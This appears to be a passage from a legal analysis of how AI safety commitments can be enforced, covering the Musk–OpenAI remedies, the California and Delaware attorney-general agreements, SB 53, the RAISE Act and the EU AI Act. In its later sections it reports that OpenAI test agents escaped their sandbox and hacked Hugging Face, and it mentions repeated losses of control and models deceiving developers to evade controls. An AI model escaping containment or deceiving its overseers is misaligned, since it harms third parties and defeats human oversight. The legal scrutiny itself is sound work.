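OpenAI called this a "legal ambush" and argued that Musk was now claiming money on the nonprofit's behalf, which Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2025 that he could not do. This argument is only partly convincing, since a donor who enforces a charitable trust is nearly always asking for something that benefits the charity. OpenAI's objection to the figures was stronger. Wazzan had testified that all the gains he calculated for the OpenAI defendants belonged to the nonprofit, so taking that money from the nonprofit and giving it back would have changed nothing. He had no figure for Altman or Brockman.

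Musk's request to remove Altman from the board also looked weak. A California statute allows only a director, the attorney general or a certain number of a nonprofit's members to seek a director's removal, and Musk had left the board in 2018. He cited two cases in which char. directors were removed, but the attorney general had brought both.

The sharpest dispute was over whether to undo the restructuring, which closed on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed and approved it. In 2024 Musk had asked the judge to block an earlier version unless they approved it. OpenAI pointed out that he did nothing to stop the final version after they approved it, and that his own expert on nonprofits had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings. In March 2026 Musk's lead trial lawyer had told the judge that the attorneys general had nothing to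 do with the case. Investors and others had also made plans that depended on the new structure.

An attorney general's approval does not always settle such a question. In *Smithers*, the New York hospital case, the court let the donor's estate challenge a deal that the attorney general had accepted. Musk also cited an antitrust case in which a court undid a merger, though the lawsuit was filed four years after the merger closed. A judge can therefore undo a completed transaction, but Musk had watched this one close, and judges tend to hold that kind of delay against someone seeking a drastic order.

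Gonzalez Rogers had scheduled the remedies hearings to begin on May 18, according to the Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026). That day, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so she never had to choose among these requests.

Of Musk's requests, the permanent injunction matters most for safety commitments. He wanted the judge to have continuing authority over "any future product release, capital raise, or corporate transaction" that affected OpenAI's founding commitments, and to punish violations as contempt of court. OpenAI called this "not remotely administrable" and was probably right, because the judge would have had to decide whether each new model was "safety-first", indefinitely and with no standard to apply.

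### Whose loss would a court measure?

If a safety commitment is binding and somebody has standing to sue, contract damages start from what the promise was worth to the injured party, normally the promisee. They don't account for the risk to everybody else.

Suppose a developer agrees to pay an outside evaluator $300,000 to test each new model before release, and then releases one untested. If the test would have cost the evaluator $250,000 to run, the evaluator loses $50,000. A developer could easily decide that releasing a model a month early was worth $50,000. An evaluator that tests for free might lose nothing.

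A court could sometimes award the cost of hiring someone else to do the work. In the Restatement's example, a homeowner whose builder abandons a monument can recover the $6,000 that another builder would charge to finish it, even though the monument is so ugly that it would lower the price of the house. Similarly, a foundation that had paid for a safety test might recover the price of a replacement. But the new evaluator would need access to the model, and a test is much less useful after release than before it.

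Judges occasionally make a party that deliberately broke an agreement give up some of its profit. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the US Supreme Court found that Nebraska had taken more river water than an agreement between the states allowed. It ordered Nebraska to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses and another $1.8 million because of Nebraska's gains. An award like this would suit a skipped safety test better than ordinary damages, because it would take away the reason for skipping the test. Such awards are still unusual, however, and the claimant would have to show how much the developer earned by breaking its promise.

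Difficulty measuring the loss can also help a claimant. Courts refuse to order someone to perform a contract if money would be good enough, and a loss that nobody can prove is a reason to think money would not be. *Sales and Leases*, a legal textbook, gives the example of a steelmaker that promises a distributor its whole output for five years and backs out after one. Nobody knows how much steel it would have made, so a judge may order it to keep supplying. The loss from a skipped safety test is also hard to prove, because nobody knows what the test would have found.

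### When will a judge order a company to act?

A court could order a company to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance, but a claimant has no automatic right to it. Under the rules reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement (2d) Sections on Specific Performance*, the promise's terms must be certain enough for a judge to write an order. A judge will refuse if the order would cause unreasonable hardship to the company or anyone else, or if enforcing it would take more court effort than the order is worth.

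In the leading English case, Argyll Stores had promised in its lease to keep a Safeway supermarket open in a Sheffield shopping center, but closed it in 1995 because it was losing money. The landlord wanted an order to reopen it. In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused the order and left the landlord with damages. The Independent's *Safeway could not be compelled to trade* reports Lord Hoffmann's explanation that the judge might have to rule repeatedly on whether Argyll was obeying the order, and could enforce it only by punishing the company for contempt.

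According to Estates Gazette, Hoffmann distinguished an order to carry on an activity from an order to achieve a result. Courts do order builders to finish buildings and tenants to make repairs, because a judge can look at the finished work. American judges have similar worries. In a 2009 case cited by the law firm Weil, a federal court in New York refused to order two companies to restore their "daily working relationship", partly because no order could specify what that meant.

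American courts have become more willing to supervise compliance with their orders, especially to protect a public interest, according to *Section 4.28 Difficulty of Supervision* (2016), part of a contracts handbook. An independent monitor can also do the supervising, like the one California's attorney general appointed to oversee the J. Paul Getty Trust in 2006 after financial misconduct by its head. A monitor could check whether an AI developer had run a list of agreed tests, but would have as much trouble as a judge in deciding what counts as "acceptable risk".

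| If a developer promised to | Would a court order it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Develop AI "safety-first" | Very unlikely | Nobody could tell from the order what would break it |
| Keep risk at an acceptable level | Very unlikely | The developer sets the level and measures the risk |
| Pause training until safeguards are ready | Possibly, if the promise defines the safeguards | The cost to the developer |
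| Give an institute a stated amount of computing power | Possibly, but money is more likely | The institute can usually buy computing power elsewhere |
| Let a named evaluator finish agreed tests before release | Quite likely | The claimant has to act before the release |
| Publish the test results within 90 days | Quite likely | A judge cannot easily tell whether the report is complete |

The outside test is the most promising of these because a judge could forbid the release until the evaluator had finished, without having to supervise the testing. The developer could then choose between letting the evaluator in and holding the model back. Courts are generally more comfortable forbidding something than ordering a company to carry out a complicated task over months.

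Timing would be a serious problem. A developer usually keeps its release dates secret, so the evaluator might not learn that the company had skipped the test until the model came out. If the company had published the model's weights, an order would come too late to stop the release. Even with advance warning, the evaluator would need an emergency injunction within days. American courts normally require a claimant to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A judge can set a low figure, but the developer would argue that every week of delay was costing it millions.

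A promise to publish results is easier to enforce, even after the deadline has passed. People can still learn something about a model they are using from a report that is three months overdue, and the judge only has to set a new deadline. The order would be more useful if the promise listed the tests the report had to cover, because otherwise a developer could comply by publishing a two-page report. The parties can also agree in advance on a payment for each missed deadline, and a judge could still order publication.

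## How did two attorneys general obtain enforceable commitments from OpenAI?

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop it. They agreed not to object, and in return OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions on who controls the business and how it makes decisions about safety. Apart from promises required by statute, few made by AI developers are as easy to enforce.

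### Why OpenAI needed them not to object

OpenAI's original nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and charitable assets in California, so either state's attorney general can sue if its directors divert those assets from the nonprofit's purpose. California supervises even out-of-state nonprofits if they do business or hold assets there. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

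In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would give up control of the business, but it would own shares in the new company and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

Lawyers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees opposed this plan in Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general. They argued that control over a leading AI developer was worth more to the charity's purpose than any amount of money, and that the directors had no legal power to give it away. They also warned that the attorneys general would lose their own power, because the new company's directors would owe the public no duty that an official could enforce. Only shareholders could sue over the balance between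 profit and public benefit, and most of them would want more profit.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun her review in October 2024, and she hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. OpenAI (2025) told the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. Musk was also suing and critics were campaigning, so the attorneys general can't take all the credit. Unlike the critics, though, they had an undoubted right to sue.

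The attorneys general did not have to prove that the first plan was unlawful. A lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring for years, and some investors had reportedly made their investment conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on profits.

### What OpenAI agreed to in California

OpenAI signed a memorandum with Bonta's office on October 27, 2025, the day before the restructuring closed. The memorandum has 28 paragraphs (California Attorney General, 2025), and the table lists those that bear most directly on safety and on keeping the state informed. "The company" is OpenAI Group PBC, the new public benefit corporation, and "the nonprofit" is the OpenAI Foundation.

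| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The company's mission will be identical to the nonprofit's | It fixes the nonprofit's mission only "as of" the restructuring |
| 4 | The company will publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018 | OpenAI did not promise to keep the text unchanged |
| 8 | The company's certificate of incorporation will require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests | OpenAI has not publicly explained which issues count |
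| 9 | The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, will have an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security | The right depends on a contract that the attorney general receives but the public has not seen |
| 10 | The committee's chair will sit only on the nonprofit's board, and may observe all the company's board meetings | An observer has no vote |
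| 11 | The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee does not have to use this power |
| 14 | Within a year, one more of the nonprofit's directors will serve only on its board | All the others may sit on both boards |
| 17 | The company will publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | The paragraph sets no date and no required contents |
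| 18 | Senior company staff will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors twice a year | The meetings are private |
| 19 | The nonprofit will give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for itself, or a move out of California | The attorney general gets a warning, but no veto |

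Paragraph 8 is probably the most important of these, because directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must consider shareholders' interests in every decision. But OpenAI promised only to put this rule in its certificate, and it kept that promise by filing the certificate. If the directors later approved a risky model because a rival was about to release one, they would violate the certificate. Proving this would require minutes or messages recording what the directors had considered.

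Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its tax filing. Critics often cite the change, but it probably did not breach the memorandum, since paragraph 3 protects the mission wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not everything OpenAI publishes about its mission.

The nonprofit controls the company through its Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove the company's directors. Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit's board can give up these shares, and several other protections last only as long as it holds them. The attorney general should get 21 days' notice of such a step, and that period would not begin until he had all the material facts. He could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. If he still objected, he would have to ask a court to block the change.

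### Why a court could enforce the memorandum

Most safety commitments have no clear promisee, but OpenAI made this one to the attorney general, acting for the people of California. In paragraph 22, he promised not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI had given him complete and accurate information. In paragraph 28, he stated that he was "expressly and solely relying" on that information and on OpenAI's representations. Both sides accepted the authority of the San Francisco Superior Court in paragraph 24, so OpenAI cannot argue that it should be sued elsewhere because it is a Delaware corporation.

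Paragraph 27 allows the memorandum to end only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI would have to persuade the attorney general to agree. Anthropic, by contrast, could drop its promise to pause by following its own procedure for changing its policy.

A document like this would help a charity suing on a pledge. The Jewish charity in the Maryland case lost because it could not point to anything it had done in response to Milton Polinger's promise. Bonta can point to his decision not to sue, and the restructuring closed the next day.

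He should not need to rely on promissory estoppel, because OpenAI also got something in exchange. Courts generally accept a promise not to pursue a doubtful claim as consideration, as long as the claim is made in good faith. The claim here was serious enough that OpenAI abandoned its first plan.

OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that the company got nothing in return for its commitments, because in paragraph 28 the attorney general "reserves all rights and waives none". But a judge would probably treat his promise not to object as an exception to that general reservation, and Bonta has in any case kept the promise. The lawyers might also point out that the terms appear under the heading "Representations", which usually refers to statements of fact. But the next line is "It is therefore agreed", and most of the terms concern what OpenAI "will" do.

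A more practical difficulty is that only the nonprofit and the attorney general are parties to the agreement. If the company broke one of the terms, Bonta would have to sue the nonprofit for failing to make its subsidiary comply. That should work as long as the nonprofit appoints the company's directors.

The memorandum also contains no fines or agreed damages, and nobody could put a dollar value on what Californians lose when a report is late. Bonta would therefore have to ask a court to order OpenAI to comply. A judge could readily order the company to appoint a director or publish a report, but would find it much harder to make directors ignore money when they consider safety.

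The memorandum gives ordinary Californians no stated right to sue. Its terms apply only to the parties (paragraph 23), and American courts generally presume that members of the public cannot enforce a government's contract unless the contract gives them that right. The attorney general and OpenAI could also end the memorandum by agreement, without a public hearing. Attorneys general sometimes change their minds, as New York's did twice during the *Smithers* case. Outsiders can only ask the attorney general to act. In May 2026, after hearing evidence from Musk's trial, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, wrote to Bonta urging him to revisit the deal.

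### Delaware's statement of no objection

Jennings obtained nearly the same commitments, apart from those about staying in California. Her office issued a "Statement of No Objection" on October 28, 2025, and she described the commitments as a condition of issuing it. A statement by one side looks less like a contract than a signed memorandum does. If OpenAI broke a term, she might have to argue that it had made definite promises to get the statement and that she had held off suing because of them. Delaware courts require clear and convincing evidence for that kind of claim, though a written list of conditions would help.

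Because the nonprofit's directors owe their duties under Delaware law, Jennings could also sue them for neglecting the charity's purpose, even if the statement created no contract. Having two attorneys general involved protects the public if one loses interest. If California agreed to end its memorandum, Delaware's conditions would remain.

### Must OpenAI stop competing with a safer project?

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to give up competing with a rival project, and to help it instead, if the rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and gets close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's stated reason is that a race late in AGI's development could leave no time for safety precautions.

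Paragraph 4 of the memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". OpenAI can satisfy the duty to publish by leaving a web page online, even if it doesn't follow the principles. The words "will use" give Bonta a better argument, because OpenAI told him that the company would act on these principles and he recorded that he was relying on what it told him. Delaware's wording is stronger, because Jennings lists as a commitment that the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission.

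A judge who accepted this argument would still have trouble applying the promise. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI could deny that a rival was safety-conscious enough, or that it was ahead. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by some of the lawyers and advocates who had opposed the restructuring. A judge would also hesitate to order one company to stop competing with another, because competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to that.

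OpenAI might also rewrite the Charter. Paragraph 19 does not require notice of such a change, although Bonta could argue that OpenAI had agreed to the version online in October 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by "five core principles", which it had published on a separate page. The Charter was still online in September with the promise intact, but OpenAI had given little sign of how it regarded the document.

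Paragraph 5 may be more useful to an attorney general than paragraph 4. It requires the nonprofit's directors to act in support of the mission, and the Charter states that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI. If the directors concluded that a safer rival was a year from AGI but pressed on because stopping would ruin the share price, the Charter would be good evidence that they had put money before the mission. However, courts give directors a lot of discretion, and most boards would record a more defensible reason.

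Without filing a lawsuit, an attorney general could ask OpenAI at one of the quarterly meetings what would trigger the promise and who would decide.

### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked the 20 commitments against public evidence. It found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially broken, one as partly kept and one as uncertain, and the last two were not yet due. The group's members had campaigned against the restructuring, but secrecy explains the large number of presumptions better than bias does. For example, the group cannot see the contract behind the safety committee's powers, which the attorney general can.

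The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Musk's trial. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models. He said that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony did not establish when or why the committee made the two requests. The committee had held its powers since September 2024, so the delays may be unrelated to the memorandum. The memorandum added a requirement that OpenAI tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to those powers.

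The committee's oversight was less visible in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but decided they did not need to stop it. The company took about a week to realize that its own agents were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face announced it.

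Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. It has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have intervened. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation. The incident does not show that OpenAI broke the memorandum, because a company could follow all of the safety terms and still make a terrible decision. Those terms set out who may decide and what they may consider.

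OpenAI met the deadline for the second independent director seven weeks early. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which was written by critics, counts the requirement as met, although paragraph 14 says the person who serves only on the nonprofit's board should be a "current" director and Christiano was new. Read strictly, that might have required an existing director to leave the company's board. But "current" could also mean a director at the time of the deadline, and Delaware's summary doesn't include the word.

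It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's first annual report is late. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026 and does not appear to have done so by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. Because paragraph 17 sets no fixed date, Bonta could argue that the report is overdue, and OpenAI could answer that "at least annually" means once in each calendar year, which would give it until December 31.

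### Was it a good bargain?

The critics wanted different things. EyesOnOpenAI had argued that OpenAI should transfer its charitable assets to a wholly independent nonprofit, citing Blue Cross of California, according to LAist. When that nonprofit health insurer became a for-profit business in the 1990s, California regulators had it put some $3 billion into new charitable foundations. An independent foundation would have had no conflict of interest, but it could not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. The lawyers behind Not For Private Gain cared most about keeping the power to stop a release. Their *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

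The attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control, but the drawback is that nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine owe one duty to humanity and another to a business that expects to sell shares to the public. Paragraph 8 addresses this conflict on paper by excluding financial considerations from safety decisions, and paragraph 21 requires yearly training on the two sets of duties. Not For Private Gain doubts that this is enough, and its report found no sign that the safety committee, whose members are part-time directors, had any staff of its own.

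Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics more reason to worry when he testified that the company "ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". But he was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, and the nonprofit doesn't need to do research to block a release. The Foundation has described the deal favorably, writing in its announcement of Christiano's appointment that the attorneys general had "helped strengthen the governance framework" and that its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

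### California's lawsuit

The attorneys general put pressure on OpenAI after the July attack. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta opened an investigation in September. He then subpoenaed the company for information, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

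In mid-November, about three weeks after the memorandum's first anniversary, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company in the San Francisco Superior Court, the court named in the memorandum. But the cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, and he did not present the case as one for breach of the memorandum.

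Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was foreseeable. He also alleges that OpenAI told him it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet decided whether any of this is true or unlawful.

Bonta's choice of unfair competition law makes sense because it lets him sue the company directly instead of going through the nonprofit, and a court can impose civil penalties. To win under the memorandum, he would have had to connect the attack to one of its paragraphs, and none of them includes a promise to keep AI agents contained.

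One part of the case comes very close to enforcing a safety commitment. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. Under California's unfair competition law, he only has to show that these statements were likely to deceive the public, while a researcher or customer who sued over them would have to show reliance and a loss. This approach works best for claims about what a company is already doing, such as monitoring its tests. A promise to pause next year is harder to challenge, because it is false when made only if the company never meant to keep it.

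The two sides also disagree about the information OpenAI was supposed to provide under the memorandum. In paragraph 18, OpenAI agreed to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" for their regular meetings. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that Bonta now says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, he may also have a claim under paragraph 18, although OpenAI could argue that the paragraph covers preparing for meetings, not answering an investigation. The lawsuit gives him a stronger tool, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce its internal records and punish it if it refuses.

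## Do laws on published safety frameworks do the same work?

A legislature can require a company to publish a safety policy and follow it. The company still writes the policy, but its duty to follow it comes from the statute. Whoever enforces the statute therefore only has to show that the company departed from its policy, and does not have to be a promisee or prove consideration or reliance. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and follow it, and in 2025 the state adopted much the same requirement for AI safety frameworks.

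### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Their safety frameworks have to cover only models above that computing threshold. A developer could therefore leave out an equally capable model trained with less computing power, and this gap may matter more as training becomes more efficient. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions.

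Each large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights, and the company's own use of its models. The framework concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. But the act only requires the company to describe its approach to each topic. A company that seldom used outside testers could probably comply by saying so.

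The company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could weaken a safeguard on March 1 and tell the public on March 31, whereas Anthropic has promised to publish changes to its own policy before they take effect. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, as long as it explained why.

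The act also bans frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Legislature analysis. For the smallest company the act covers in full, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act does not specify whether each day or each model counts as a separate violation, so a court could impose a higher total.

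SB 53 does not expressly let the attorney general ask a judge to make a company follow its own framework. He would probably have to use California's unfair competition law, which SB 53 leaves intact. Private claimants may also be able to use that law in narrow cases. It lets people who have lost money or property through an unlawful business practice ask a court to stop it, even if the statute that makes the practice unlawful gives them no right to sue. SB 53 reserves its penalty for the attorney general but does not mention this kind of claim.

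Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can report a violation to the attorney general, and if the company punishes them for it, they can sue and recover their legal fees. This may be one of the act's more useful provisions, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company followed its framework.

### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so of the two state laws, only California's is in force as of December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York act on March 27, 2026. The law firm Davis Polk says the act requires large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a safety framework. The amendments copied California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

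| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 under the act's timetable |
| Must companies follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they sign the code |
| Minimum safeguards | Almost none | Few, but regulators can add rules | The act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks |
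| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

The main difference between New York's law and California's is that New York's gives a regulator power to write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office for this within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office could, for example, try to define what a framework must contain, leaving companies less freedom to choose their own terms.

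The European Union relies less on companies' own promises. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and follow it. Meta refused to sign the code, but the act still applies to it. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

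On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to persuade a court. Congress could override state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law takes precedence. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

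Members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft of a national AI law by June 2026. Around the same time, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the state laws, including California's and New York's, into federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calls this "reverse federalism". As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have overridden either state's law.

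### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break the law?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards the framework required.

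OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

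One column of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards required for models with High cybersecurity capability. These include protections against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in a neighboring column, which describes the risk.

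The critics therefore have the better reading of the requirement, but OpenAI has a reasonable defense. Elsewhere, the framework lists a model's inability to act autonomously as one way to show that it could not cause severe harm by itself. OpenAI could argue that it met the requirement by testing for autonomy and finding too little. The tests are weak support for that argument, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Because the requirement concerns internal deployment, the state would also need evidence of how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model to win.

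An honest mistake would not be a complete defense. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, so it might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken any public action over the release since then. The office said in its announcement of the September subpoena to OpenAI, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. The cover of its November lawsuit against OpenAI does not cite SB 53.

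SB 53 also helped little when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that is less certain. The exclusion applies to a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and did not ask the agents to escape. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show that the agents used deception and that the incident revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

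### Do companies promise less when the law holds them to it?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it, and the act lets it choose an easier plan. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the act demanded little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework.

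| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous models | OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but makes no promise to halt development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties", if it thinks a release warrants this and testing is feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
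| Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | It reviews the risks, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and assesses safeguards. Senior leaders can reject its advice | Its recommendations inform the decision |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents, and requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models | Covers them "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight |
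| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and wider loss of control |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on certain conditions | No such exception |
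| Changes | No deadline for publishing them | OpenAI will publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days |

The first four rows broadly follow Not For Private Gain's list of what OpenAI left out, the most serious being the promise to halt development. The list doesn't include the last four rows, where the new document is broader or stricter. Much of that improvement comes from the laws. For instance, the lower harm threshold and the 30-day deadline both follow SB 53. The law seems to have raised the minimum in the areas it mentions, but OpenAI kept its most expensive promise, to halt development, out of the document that the state can fine it for violating.

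OpenAI (2026), by contrast, described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, when it published the new framework. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, with a separate framework for complying with SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A donor might likewise sign a binding pledge of $1 million and tell the charity that she hopes to give $5 million, and the charity would be worse off if the law made her choose between promising $5 million and promising nothing. A company may also be more willing to experiment with ambitious rules if a badly worded one cannot lead to a fine. And no statute penalized OpenAI for breaking its framework before 2026, so the new document adds some legal duties and removes hardly any.

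Whether the two can coexist depends on whether the voluntary policy still affects what the company does. OpenAI's Astra model tested this. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching the highest, "Critical" thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also paused some training and testing. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on August 28. On September 1, it published *Path to Astra*, which designated Astra its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability.

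OpenAI had not published the new framework by then, and apparently still had not by early December. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards it should have written down in advance. OpenAI could answer that it promised to halt until it had "specified" adequate safeguards, and that it announced some for Astra. The framework does not require the safeguards to appear in its own text. The promise seems to have had some effect, because OpenAI slowed its work for a while when no law required it to. The company also decided for itself when it had done enough to resume.

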